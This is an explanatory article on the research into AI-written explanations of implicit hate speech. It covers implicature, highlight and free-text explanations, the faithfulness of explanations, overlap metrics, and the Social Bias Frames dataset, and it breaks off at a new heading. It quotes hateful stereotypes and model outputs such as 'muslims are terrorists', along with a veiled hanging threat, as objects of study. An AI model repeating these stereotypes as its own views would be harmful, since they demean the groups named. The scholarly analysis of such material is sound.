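# Explaining why a statement is harmful: implied meaning, target groups and the quality of machine-written explanations

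## From toxicity labels to written explanations

Explaining harmful language is a task in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Given a statement, a language model (a program that has learned to predict and produce text) explains in ordinary words why the statement may harm people. A standard example is "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". The sentence contains no slur or insult, yet most listeners hear the claim that women candidates are less qualified. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2020), which made the example known, pointed out that most detection tools of the late 2010s would at best have labelled such a sentence as harmful or not, without giving a reason.

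### How a listener gets from the words to the claim

The philosopher H. P. Grice coined the term *implicature* for what a speaker means without saying it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers that she has to work. She hasn't mentioned the party, but Alan understands that she isn't going. He assumes that Barb is being cooperative, which for Grice meant being truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the conversation requires. Her answer would be irrelevant unless work kept her from the party, so Alan infers that it does.

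The same reasoning applies to the hiring sentence. The speaker has said that the company should not lower its standards in order to hire more women. This remark is relevant only if the speaker thinks hiring more women would require lower standards, which would be true only if too few women could meet the current ones. The speaker can see that a listener will infer this and has done nothing to prevent it. So the listener concludes that the speaker thinks women are less qualified and is willing to have that understood. A listener who knows the stereotype makes the inference almost instantly.

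A speaker can cancel an implicature of this kind without contradicting themselves. If the manager adds, "and we won't have to, because plenty of good women are applying", listeners no longer have reason to draw the inference. This is also why it is hard to hold speakers responsible for what such sentences imply. If challenged, the manager can claim to have only been defending standards. ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Hatred*, describe extremist groups using coded language to mobilise followers while keeping this sort of plausible deniability.

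Grice's theory has a weakness that matters when a machine does the inferring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reasoning that yields the implicatures people mean can just as easily yield ones that nobody means, and a remark is often compatible with several cooperative intentions. "Women are less qualified" is the most likely reading of the manager's sentence, but the manager may not believe that and may have been objecting to one clumsy proposal to drop an entrance exam.

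Strictly speaking, an implicature is something the speaker means, which a listener can only infer. Research on microaggressions deals largely with cases where the listener's inference differs from what the speaker meant. According to *Experiencing Microaggression*, Chester Pierce coined the word in the 1970s for the subtle, often automatic put-downs that Black Americans experienced. Researchers now apply it to many other groups. A typical case is asking a colleague where she is "really" from, on the assumption that she must be foreign, though the asker may only be curious. *Microaggressions and Coping with Linkages for Mentoring* quotes the usual definition, by Sue and colleagues, which includes slights "whether intentional or unintentional".

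People disagree about how much a speaker's intent matters. Among the American students interviewed for *Is microaggression an oxymoron?*, some thought a remark was a microaggression because it lacked intent, while others thought a remark without intent should not count as racism at all. *Redefining Toxicity* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) defines toxicity by the stress a message causes the listener when it breaks the norms of the situation, so a kindly meant flirtatious joke can be toxic, while a vicious insult in Chinese is not if the recipient can't read Chinese. The paper measures toxicity by the share of replies that are negative, which shows that people took a message badly but not what they took it to mean. A written explanation has to distinguish what the speaker meant from what listeners may understand. The text can support "listeners may gather that women are less qualified",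 whereas "the speaker believes women are less qualified" is a claim about the speaker's mind.

### A label, some highlighted words, a sentence

A program might label the hiring sentence "offensive". It might instead return the sentence with some words marked, perhaps "lower our standards" and "women", or give a free-text explanation: "This implies that women are less qualified, because it treats hiring more of them as a matter of lowering standards."

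*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) defines highlights as parts of the input that explain a prediction. Good highlights are compact and sufficient to support the verdict. Free-text explanations can also use information from outside the input. The hiring example requires this, since neither "less" nor "qualified" occurs in the sentence. Highlighting individual words doesn't work there either, because the harm comes from how the sentence combines them. "Women" is harmless, and so is "lower our standards" in a debate about drinking water. A sufficient highlight would have to cover nearly the whole sentence, so it would not be compact and the reader would learn nothing from it.

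Highlights work for *explicit hate*, which attacks a group directly and usually in recognisable words. *Why Is It Hate Speech?* (2022) found that the highlights of both people and trained models concentrate on particular abusive words in such posts. *Implicit hate* disparages a group through coded or indirect language such as sarcasm, metaphor or euphemism. ElSherief and colleagues give the example of the tweet "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans", which mocks the company for supposedly employing only non-citizens or, in the context of the hate group concerned, non-white people. Swear words occur in only 3.2% of the hateful posts in their collection, against about 70% in two older collections. The gap is partly due to their filtering out tweets that contained known explicit terms, but it still shows how much hateful material remains once the obvious words are gone.

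Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *ParsHate*, measured how highlighting differs between explicit and implicit hate. Three native speakers read 10,000 Persian tweets and, wherever they found hate, marked the shortest stretch of text that justified the label. The researchers then compared these marks with those of a fine-tuned Llama 3 model using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed words and wrongly marked ones. The model scored 58 on explicit hate and 14 on implicit hate, and in 80% of its failures on implicit hate it marked nothing. Only about 7% of the hateful tweets, a little over 200, were implicit, so the lower score is based on a small sample and the model had few such tweets to learn from.

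One of the tweets asks Iranian clerics what colour of rope they prefer. Readers who know the idiom recognise a call for hanging, phrased as an offer of choice. The annotators could mark the words about the rope, but a moderator who didn't know the idiom would need a sentence explaining it. However, a free-text explanation can assert something false, whereas a highlight can at worst point to the wrong words.

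### Fine-tuning and prompting

Fine-tuning is further training for a model that already handles general text. The trainer pairs each statement with an explanation and joins them into one string, such as the hiring sentence, a separator and "women are less qualified". Reading from left to right, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Sap and colleagues, who trained the early models GPT and GPT-2 on strings that also held several yes-or-no labels, minimised $\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log p(w_i \mid w_{0:i-1})$, where $N$ is the number of tokens and $w_i$ is the token at position $i$. If the model gives "qualified" a probability of 0.1 after "women are less", that token adds about 2.3 to the sum, compared with about 0.7 at a probability of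 0.5. After training, the model is given a new statement and the separator, and it continues the string token by token. The formula measures how probable the model makes the annotator's wording, not whether an explanation is right, so favouring "women are not as capable" would do little to reduce $\mathcal{L}$ here even though it makes nearly the same point.

Prompting gives a model a written instruction without training it further. The instruction might ask the model to name the group that a sentence refers to and say what the sentence implies about them. Prompting is called zero-shot when the instruction includes no solved examples and few-shot when it includes some. The method needs no training set and the instruction is quick to change, but the answer depends on what the model has already learned. *Tox-BART* (Yadav, Masud and colleagues, 2024) reports that human evaluators found the explanations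 of a small trained model more precise than those of zero-shot GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, but Bokaei and colleagues still found a gap in 2026 on the simpler task of labelling tweets as hateful or not: zero-shot GPT-5 scored 68.0, a fine-tuned Llama 3 scored 79.0, and Llama 3 without fine-tuning scored only 49.9. Implicit hate made up 22% of GPT-5's misses and 31% of the fine-tuned model's, though GPT-5 also flagged more harmless figures of speech.

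### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation can convince its reader and still misdescribe how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the two terms that researchers now use for this distinction. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the model's process for reaching its prediction.

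Suppose a classifier has learned from its training data to flag any sentence in which "women" appears near "hire". A separate model, trained on explanations that people wrote, then adds: "This implies that women are less qualified." The explanation is plausible and even correct about the sentence, but it is unfaithful, because the classifier would also have flagged "we hope to hire more women this year". A moderator who believed the explanation would wrongly trust the classifier with the next post. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all, using the example of a judge who consults a program about whether an offender will reoffend.

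Human ratings of explanations measure plausibility, even when raters are asked about faithfulness. To judge faithfulness, raters would already have to understand the model, and then they would not need the explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the usual training of chatbots, which uses people's preferences between answers, may itself favour explanations that sound good over faithful ones.

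Nobody can observe a model's true reasoning and compare it with the written explanation, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. In one test, they insert a word that changes the model's verdict and check whether the explanation mentions it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reviews a range of such tests and concludes that the matter is still open. A test may be measuring faithfulness or only whether the model's outputs are consistent with one another.

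How much an explanation's faithfulness to a classifier matters depends on the question. An explanation of why a sentence is harmful is about language, so it can be good without describing how any classifier reached its decision. But a user who asks why the system flagged their post needs an explanation that reflects how the system made that decision.

### Who wants explanations, and whose reading they get

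Moderators ask both questions, because they have to judge the post and decide how far to rely on the tool that sent it to them. Sap and colleagues proposed detailed explanations that moderators and ordinary users could "consider and verify". Users whose posts a platform has removed mainly want to know the system's actual grounds, which some laws now require platforms to give them. People who write counterspeech, which answers hateful posts instead of deleting them, need the implied claim in plain words, such as "women are less qualified", because they can't rebut a label like "offensive: yes".

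The main worry is that people judge offence differently, so there may be no single explanation to aim for. When Sap and colleagues asked three workers about each post, pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time on whether it was offensive. Corrected for chance, that is a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what guessing would produce. Agreement on a label does not guarantee agreement on the reason. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Disagreeing Rationales* that annotators can highlight different words to support the same label. In *HateXplain* (2020), one of the two collections they use, alpha is 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlighted words.

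Some of this disagreement comes from differences in knowledge. Bokaei and colleagues' Persian annotators agreed least on tweets with cultural or historical references, mostly because one annotator recognised an allusion that another had missed. Likewise, Black participants in *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) picked out stereotypes and underlying intent that non-Black participants often overlooked, for example in a post remarking that certain people "must be naturally athletic". A good explanation could reduce such disagreements by showing readers what they missed. It is much less likely to settle a dispute between people who both see the implication but disagree about whether it is offensive.

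A model that learns from written explanations reproduces the interpretations of the people who wrote them. Of the workers who wrote explanations for Sap and colleagues, 82% were White and 4% were Black.

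## How BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore score an explanation

Rating thousands of machine-written explanations by hand takes a long time, so researchers usually use a program. It compares each explanation, the *candidate*, with a reference, often one that an annotator wrote about the same statement, and uses a *metric* to express the comparison as a number. The best-known metrics come from other tasks. Researchers designed BLEU for machine translation in 2002 and ROUGE for summaries in 2004, and both are still widely used. *References Matter* (2025) found ROUGE in 79% of recent conference papers on summarisation and the newer BERTScore in 44%.

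### Counting shared words

BLEU-2 looks at the single words and the two-word sequences in the candidate. For sequences of $n$ words, it calculates a precision, the share of the candidate's sequences that also occur in the reference:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min(C_g, R_g)}{\sum_g C_g}$$

Here $g$ runs over the different $n$-word sequences in the candidate, $C_g$ is the number of times $g$ occurs in the candidate, and $R_g$ is the number of times it occurs in the reference. Taking the smaller of the two counts, known as *clipping*, stops repetition from inflating the score. If the reference contains "women" once, the candidate "women women women women" gets a one-word precision of 1/4 instead of 1.

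BLEU-2 is the geometric mean of the two precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty $B$ that depends on the candidate's length $c$ and the reference's length $r$:

$$\text{BLEU-2} = B\sqrt{p_1\,p_2}, \qquad B = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases}$$

The reference in the hiring example is "women are less qualified". Without the brevity penalty, a model could get a perfect score by writing only "women are", since both words and the pair appear in the reference. The penalty lowers that score to $e^{-1}$, or 0.37.

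ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $\ell$ words, then

$$P = \frac{\ell}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{\ell}{r}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is again a precision. $R$, the recall, is the share of the reference that the candidate covers, and $F_1$ is high only when both are high.

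Now suppose a model gets the stereotype backwards and writes "women are more qualified". Three of its four words occur in the reference, so $p_1 = 3/4$. Only one of its three word pairs, "women are", occurs there, so $p_2 = 1/3$. The lengths are equal, so the penalty is 1 and BLEU-2 is $\sqrt{3/4 \times 1/3} = 0.50$. The longest common subsequence is "women are qualified", so precision, recall and ROUGE-L are all 0.75.

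| Candidate | Words shared | Pairs shared | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| women are less qualified | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| women are more qualified | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| women are not as capable | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| female candidates lack the needed skills | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |

Both metrics score the opposite claim higher than two sound explanations, and they give zero to the paraphrase that a moderator might find most helpful. The stereotype depends entirely on the word "less", but it is only one of four words and counts no more than "are".

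BLEU has a further problem with short texts. "Female candidates are unqualified" shares a word with the reference but no pair of adjacent words, and because the geometric mean multiplies the precisions, a single zero makes the whole score 0. Programs that score single sentences often avoid this by adding a small amount to the counts, so they may give a low positive number where the formula gives 0. Standard BLEU avoids the problem by adding up the matches over a whole test set before dividing, so its score describes a system rather than any one of its explanations.

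### Comparing vectors

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. It takes its name from BERT, an early language model that turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, calculate this similarity for every pairing of a reference token with a candidate token. Call it $s_{ij}$ for token $i$ of the reference and token $j$ of the candidate. Each token then takes its best match in the other text:

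$$R = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \max_{j} s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c} \max_{i} s_{ij}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $r$ and $c$ are again the lengths of the reference and the candidate, but counted in tokens. The matching is *greedy*: each token is matched to the most similar token in the other text, regardless of the other matches, so two tokens can have the same match. An optional setting gives rare words more weight. This would probably help little in the hiring example, because "less" is common in statements of this kind.

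Word mover's distance is the smallest total movement needed to move all the word vectors of one text onto those of the other, so a small distance means that the texts are similar. *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors* (Kaster, Zhao and Eger, 2021) describes MoverScore as applying this method to BERT's vectors.

BLEURT is a learned metric. It passes the reference and the candidate through BERT, and a final layer predicts a quality score. Its developers trained it first on altered Wikipedia text and then on human ratings of translations.

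In principle BERTScore can range from -1 to 1, but in practice it stays within a narrow band near the top. Zhang and colleagues suspect the geometry of the vectors, which gives even unrelated texts fairly high cosines. To make the numbers easier to read, they scored a million pairs of random sentences from web pages, averaged the results to get a baseline $b$, and rescaled:

$$\hat{F}_1 = \frac{F_1 - b}{1-b}$$

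Rescaling turns a score equal to the baseline into 0, and one halfway between the baseline and 1 into 0.5. It doesn't change the order of the candidates, but a rescaled score in one paper isn't comparable with an unscaled score in another.

BERTScore is a clear improvement for the paraphrase in the hiring example. "Women" can match "female" and "qualified" can match "skills", so the explanation gets credit even though it shares no words with the reference. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first sentence shares more words with the reference. They also tested the metrics on pairs of questions that differ mainly in word order, such as one about flights from New York to Florida and one about flights from Florida to New York. Given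 one true paraphrase and one false one, BLEU scored the true one higher 53% of the time and BERTScore did so 69% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

### Opposite claims

The candidate "women are more qualified" is harder for BERTScore to score correctly. Three of its words have obvious matches in the reference. The fourth, "more", appears in much the same contexts as "less", and models tend to give such words similar vectors. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) measured the effect in translations where the researchers had inserted a serious sentiment error. With one such error, BERTScore still averaged 0.85, and the paper concludes that the metric does not adequately register when a word is changed into its opposite. The 0.85 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated sentences would have scored.

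A larger test gave a more favourable result. In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) made a single change to each of about 1,000 machine translations per error type, for example by negating the verb or swapping a word for its antonym. BERTScore scored the unaltered version higher in 98% of the cases they classed as critical, which include negations and antonyms, while BLEU did so in 80%.

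But a metric's score can drop too little for anyone to notice. Karpinska and colleagues therefore also measured sensitivity, which is the drop caused by an error divided by the drop caused by an empty output. BERTScore's sensitivity was 0.04 for a wrong number and 0.07 for a wrong gender, but 0.33 for writing the sentence in lower case. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) report that a later version of BLEURT had a sensitivity of only 0.15 for negation and 0.09 for antonyms. They then trained a small BLEURT model on tens of thousands of sentence pairs, many of them negated, and raised its sensitivity to 0.93 for negation and 0.38 for antonyms.

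Neither measure tests whether a sound paraphrase scores higher than a near-copy with the wrong meaning, which is what matters most in the hiring example. Chen and Eger (2022) tested this in *MENLI* by pairing a paraphrase of each reference with a version of the reference containing one key error. They counted how often each metric scored the paraphrase higher. Guessing would give 50%. Averaged over twelve kinds of error, including negation, wrong names and wrong numbers, the rate was 33% for single-sentence BLEU, 34% for ROUGE, 65% for BERTScore and 75% for BLEURT. When they left out errors of grammar, spelling and word order, BERTScore's rate fell to 61%.

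In one case, the reference describes what President George W. Bush says he believes. BERTScore gave 0.980 to a faithful rewording and 0.982 to a copy of the reference that called Bush "she". Unscaled BERTScore values can also be very close together, as they are here.

Kaster and colleagues offer an explanation for such failures. They used regression to estimate how much different kinds of similarity account for BERTScore's values on translation data. Word overlap had a weight of 0.61, and human-rated similarity of meaning had a weight of 0.27. BERTScore still favors shared wording, though less than BLEU does.

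Chen and Eger address this with a model trained to decide whether one text implies another. "Women are more qualified" contradicts the reference, so such a model should give it a low score no matter how many words the two share. Their metrics chose correctly in about 92% of cases involving errors of meaning. They were worse than BERTScore at matching people's ratings of ordinary translations, but a weighted average of the two kinds of metric worked better than BERTScore alone. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) still names negation as one of the main problems with metrics that compare vectors.

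### More than one reference

A single reference contains only one wording, so an obvious remedy is to collect more references. BLEU pools them by counting each word or word pair in the candidate no more often than it appears in any single reference, and it uses the reference closest in length for the brevity penalty. ROUGE compares the candidate with each reference separately and takes either the highest score or the average. BERTScore takes the highest. BLEURT has no built-in method for combining references, so researchers usually also take the highest score.

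Suppose a second annotator had written "women lack the needed skills". The paraphrase "female candidates lack the needed skills" now shares four of its six words and three of its five word pairs with a reference, and its BLEU-2 rises from 0 to 0.63, above the opposite claim's 0.50. Its ROUGE-L rises to 0.73 if the program takes the higher of the two reference scores, still just below the opposite claim's 0.75. If the program averages them, the paraphrase gets 0.36 and the opposite claim 0.49. An extra reference gives credit to more correct explanations but does not penalise the opposite claim.

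Most summary datasets have one reference per text, and *References Matter* shows how much a score depends on who wrote that reference. The researchers scored human summaries of news articles against other people's summaries of the same articles. On average, the best- and worst-scoring human summaries of an article were about 35 points apart on ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap on a scale of 0 to 100, whereas the outputs of different models were less than 20 points apart. Human summaries averaged below 30 on ROUGE-L. A low score therefore doesn't show that a text is bad, since summaries by competent people also score low against each other.

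The researchers then drew sets of references at random, ranked the same models with each set and compared the rankings. With one reference per text, BLEU's rankings agreed only weakly or moderately from one set to another, as did ROUGE's, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. BLEURT's rankings were the most stable on the news summaries.

### Checking a metric against people

A metric is good if its scores match human readers' judgments. To test this, researchers ask several people to rate the same explanations, perhaps from 1 to 7 for informativeness and again for clarity. They check that the raters agree with each other before comparing the ratings with the metric's scores.

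Raw agreement is misleading because people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Say two raters sort 100 explanations into good and bad, each calls 70 of them good, and they agree on 80. By chance they would agree on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$, so kappa is $0.22/0.42 = 0.52$. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

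$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. It copes with missing ratings, and on a numerical scale it can treat a 6 against a 7 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 7. When alpha is low, the raters' average is itself unreliable, and even an excellent metric can't track it closely.

The usual next step is Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. If there are no ties,

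$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of explanations and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of explanation $i$. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give -1, and unrelated ones come out near 0.

BLEU-2 and ROUGE-L both rank the four candidates in the table in the order shown. A sensible reader might keep the exact copy first, put "female candidates lack the needed skills" second, leave "women are not as capable" third and move "women are more qualified" to the bottom. Two candidates have then moved two places each, so the squared differences add up to 8 and $\rho = 1 - 48/60 = 0.2$. Kendall's correlation, another common choice, compares the order of each pair of candidates. The two rankings order three pairs the same way and three differently, which gives 0. Four candidates are far too few for a real test, but correlations can be modest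 in real tests too. In *Chain of Explanation* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2023), no metric's correlation with ratings of hate speech explanations exceeded 0.5.

### Good at ranking systems, bad at judging explanations

Researchers calculate these correlations at two levels. An item-level correlation compares the metric's score for each explanation with the human rating of that explanation. A system-level correlation first averages the scores and the ratings for each system, then compares the averages. In Chen and Eger's results for translation, BLEU had an average correlation of 0.38 with people at item level and 0.76 at system level. BERTScore had 0.62 and 0.80. (These are Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves instead of their ranks, and the test sets for the two levels were not identical.)

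Averaging over many explanations can cancel much of the error in individual scores. A metric may score one explanation too low because the model used an unexpected synonym and the next too high because it copied a phrase. If these errors are independent and typically about 0.3 in size, the error in an average over 900 explanations is about $0.3/\sqrt{900} = 0.01$, so a real difference in quality between two systems can be visible in their average scores. Averaging doesn't help a moderator who reads one explanation, so a system-level correlation doesn't justify hiding individual explanations that score below some threshold.

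A model fine-tuned on annotators' explanations learns their phrasing, while a prompted model may make the same points in different words. BLEU and ROUGE would then give the prompted model lower scores on item after item. Because these errors always favour the fine-tuned model, they would not average out over a larger test set, which would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Even at system level, results from translation may not carry over to tasks that allow more freedom of wording. Zhang and colleagues compared twelve image-captioning systems, using about five reference captions for each image. BLEU's correlation with people's judgements of the systems was -0.02, compared with 0.97 for German-to-English translation. On the captions, the correlation was 0.89 for BERTScore's recall but only 0.32 for its $F_1$, the version Zhang and colleagues generally recommend for translation.

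## Social Bias Frames (2020): naming the target group and the implied stereotype

Sap and colleagues wanted a model to state which group a post disparages and what the post implies about that group. They defined a frame of seven questions, collected answers for 44,671 social media posts, and trained GPT and GPT-2 to answer the questions for new posts. Researchers still use both the questions and the data.

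### Seven questions in a fixed order

Five of the questions have set answers and two ask for free text.

| Variable | What the annotator decides | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Could the post offend anyone? | yes, maybe, no |
| Intent | Did the author mean to offend? | yes, probably, probably not, no |
| Lewdness | Does it contain or hint at sexual content? | yes, maybe, no |
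| Group implication | Does it target a group or only an individual? | group, individual |
| Target group | Which group? | free text, with a list of suggestions |
| Implied statement | Which stereotype about the group? | free text |
| In-group language | Does the author seem to belong to the group? | yes, maybe, no |

Every annotator answers the first three questions, but only those who think the post might be offensive answer the question about groups. If the post targets a group, the annotator picks or types the group's name and writes two to four stereotypes about it in simple phrases such as "women are ...", without copying from the post. The last question is there because a reclaimed slur or a self-mocking joke is often less offensive when it comes from a member of the group.

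One post in the collection jokes about being unable to pronounce the names of Korean artists. Its frame marks the post as offensive, not meant to offend, not lewd, and aimed at a group. It gives the target group as "Korean folks" and the implied stereotype as "have weird names", and records that the author is not Korean. A tweet that uses a swear word to praise a music video is marked as not offensive, not meant to offend, and not lewd, and its frame has no further entries.

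On the form, annotators write which stereotype the post "referenced or implied". A post can reference a stereotype to mock it or because its author believes it, and none of the seven questions distinguishes the two.

### The posts and the people who annotated them

Social Bias Frames cites an estimate that toxic posts make up less than 4% of online content, so a random sample would have contained few of them. The researchers therefore collected posts from places where toxic ones are common. The resulting Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) has 15,945 posts from Reddit, 16,688 tweets from older datasets of abusive language, and 12,039 posts from hate communities such as Stormfront and Gab. Nearly a third of the corpus comes from three Reddit forums for deliberately offensive jokes. Only 2,011 posts, under 5%, come from a collection of possible microaggressions, the kind of remark most like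 the hiring sentence. A model trained on SBIC therefore has far fewer examples of such remarks to learn from than of deliberately offensive jokes.

Three workers annotated each post. Their answers name 1,414 groups and contain about 34,000 distinct pairs of a group and a stereotype. Averaged over the questions, pairs of workers agreed 82.4% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45. Alpha was highest for lewdness (0.62) and lower for intent (0.46). Workers agreed 94% of the time on whether the author belonged to the group, but alpha was only 0.17. About 5% of the answers to that question were "yes", so two workers answering at random in those proportions would agree about 90% of the time.

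Pairs of annotators named exactly the same target group in 80.2% of cases. Sap and colleagues give no agreement figure for the implied statements, and one would be hard to calculate because the statements are free text. They can differ widely. For a joke in which a teacher scolds a black pupil for missing the bin with a paper ball, one annotator wrote that black men should be good at basketball and another that black people "do not take things seriously".

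The workers all lived in the United States or Canada, and 82% of them were White. Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, add that 63% were liberal and 20% conservative. They also trained a model to predict how much the annotators of a post would disagree about its offensiveness. Its F1 was 66.0 from the text alone, 85.6 when the input also described one annotator's age, politics, race and gender, and 65.4 when the input listed these details for all the annotators together. The gain with one annotator per input is not strong evidence that the makeup of the pool matters, because that version repeats each post several times. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this works like oversampling, so the repetition may account for much of the gain.

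### Turning a frame into a string

A language model predicts tokens, so the researchers *linearised* each frame, which means they wrote it out as a single sequence. For the joke about Korean names, the sequence is:

1. a start marker and the words of the post;
2. a separator, then one token each for "not lewd", "offensive", "not meant to offend" and "aimed at a group";
3. a separator, then "Korean folks";
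4. a separator, then "have weird names";
5. a separator, then a token for "author not in the group", and an end marker.

Social Bias Frames reduced the graded answers to two values, counting "maybe" and "probably" as yes, and added two new tokens to the model's vocabulary for each of the five questions with set answers. Each training sequence contains one post, one group and one stereotype, so a post with five annotated stereotypes produces five sequences. Three quarters of the posts were used for training, and the rest were split equally between a development set, for choosing settings, and a test set.

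The researchers started from GPT, which had been trained on fiction, and GPT-2, which had been trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. They fine-tuned both on these sequences, minimising the same cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}$ as in the hiring example. Slots that a frame leaves empty, such as the target group of a harmless post, add nothing to the loss.

The model can fill in the frame for a new post using *greedy decoding*, which takes the most probable token at every step, or *sampling*, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. When sampling, the researchers generated ten frames and kept the one the model scored highest.

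Both models process text from left to right, so each answer can depend only on what comes before it. If the model names the wrong group, it will probably generate a stereotype about that group. It also classifies the post as offensive or not before generating the explanation, so the explanation can't influence the classification.

The model's answers can also contradict each other. It may mark a post as harmless and then name a group that the post offends, which the annotation form does not allow. *Constrained decoding* is meant to correct this. After greedy decoding, a program recalculates the probabilities of the fixed answers and searches for the most probable combination, given the text the model generated.

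Suppose the model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.45 and "aimed at a group" a probability of 0.8. Taken separately, the likelier answers are "not offensive" and "aimed at a group", but the frame doesn't allow that combination. If we treat the two answers as independent for simplicity, "offensive" with "aimed at a group" has a probability of 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36, and "not offensive" with no group has a probability of 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11. The program would therefore change the first answer to "offensive".

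The repair made little difference. It raised GPT-2's ROUGE-L for implied statements from 41.4 to 43.5 on the development data but lowered it from 46.5 to 44.9 on the test data. The F1 for offensiveness didn't change on either set.

### Results on the test set

With greedy decoding, GPT-2 reached an F1 of 78.8 for offensiveness. Of the posts it labeled offensive, 89.8% were offensive by the annotators' combined judgment, but it missed about 30% of the posts that they considered offensive. The F1 was 78.6 for intent, 80.7 for lewdness and 69.9 for whether a post targets a group. The model never labeled a test post as in-group language.

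For the two free-text answers, the researchers compared the generated text with everything the annotators had written about the post. The target group scored 77.0 on BLEU-2 and 71.3 on ROUGE-L, while the implied statement scored 52.2 and 46.5. Sap and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of possible answers, since there are only 1,414 groups but tens of thousands of stereotypes.

The group scores are also somewhat inflated. The annotation form suggested names such as "black folks" and "asian folks", so a model that gives one of these when the other is correct still matches one word out of two and gets a ROUGE-L of 50.

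On the development data, the metrics disagree about which decoding method works better:

| GPT-2, development data | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Target group, BLEU-2 | 74.2 | 83.2 |
| Target group, ROUGE-L | 64.6 | 33.7 |
| Target group, word mover's distance (lower is better) | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Implied statement, BLEU-2 | 49.8 | 44.3 |
| Implied statement, ROUGE-L | 41.4 | 17.8 |
| Implied statement, word mover's distance (lower is better) | 2.96 | 3.31 |

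Sampling scores clearly better for the target group on BLEU-2 and word mover's distance, but its ROUGE-L score falls by almost half. Whether a team recommended sampling for naming groups would therefore have depended on whether it reported only BLEU-2 or only ROUGE-L. The names are only one or two words long, so ordinary differences between the metrics can't explain such a large gap. Blank answers may be part of the cause, because the scores depend on how a program handles posts where only the model or only the annotators name a group. The paper doesn't explain how such posts were scored.

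### Generic stereotypes in place of the implication

Small differences in such scores are weak evidence of quality, so Sap and colleagues also read a hand-picked set of outputs from the development data. In one post, the writer complains that the election Hamas won in Gaza was "one man, one vote, one time". The annotators took this to imply that Muslims are authoritarian. GPT-2 wrote "muslims are terrorists", a common stereotype that has nothing to do with how elections work. For the joke about the pupil and the paper ball, it wrote "black people are trash". The word "trash" appears in that post as the thing the boy is aiming at.

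This kind of error barely lowers the overlap scores. One of the annotators' phrases for the Hamas post was "muslims are authoritarians". "Muslims are terrorists" shares two of its three words and one of its two word pairs with that phrase, so it scores 58 on BLEU-2 and 67 on ROUGE-L, both above the model's averages on the test set.

The model did better when the post almost spelled out the stereotype. For a post that calls liberals liars and uses an insulting name for them, it wrote "liberals are stupid", the same words one annotator had written. Sap and colleagues conclude that the model relies on word associations and often produces statements about the group that don't follow from the post.

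In another post, the author says that all-female casts bother them, though they have never noticed the hundreds of films they've watched with no female characters. The annotators had written that women aren't good actors and can't play leading roles, but GPT-2 named no group or implication. Sap and colleagues count this as a subtle bias that the model missed. But the post reads most naturally as mockery of people who complain about all-female casts, in which case its author rejects the stereotype. An explanation that reported only "women can't be in leading roles" would then name the right stereotype but mislead a moderator about the post's author, and the frame has no field for recording the irony.

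### CO-STAR: adding the topic of the stereotype

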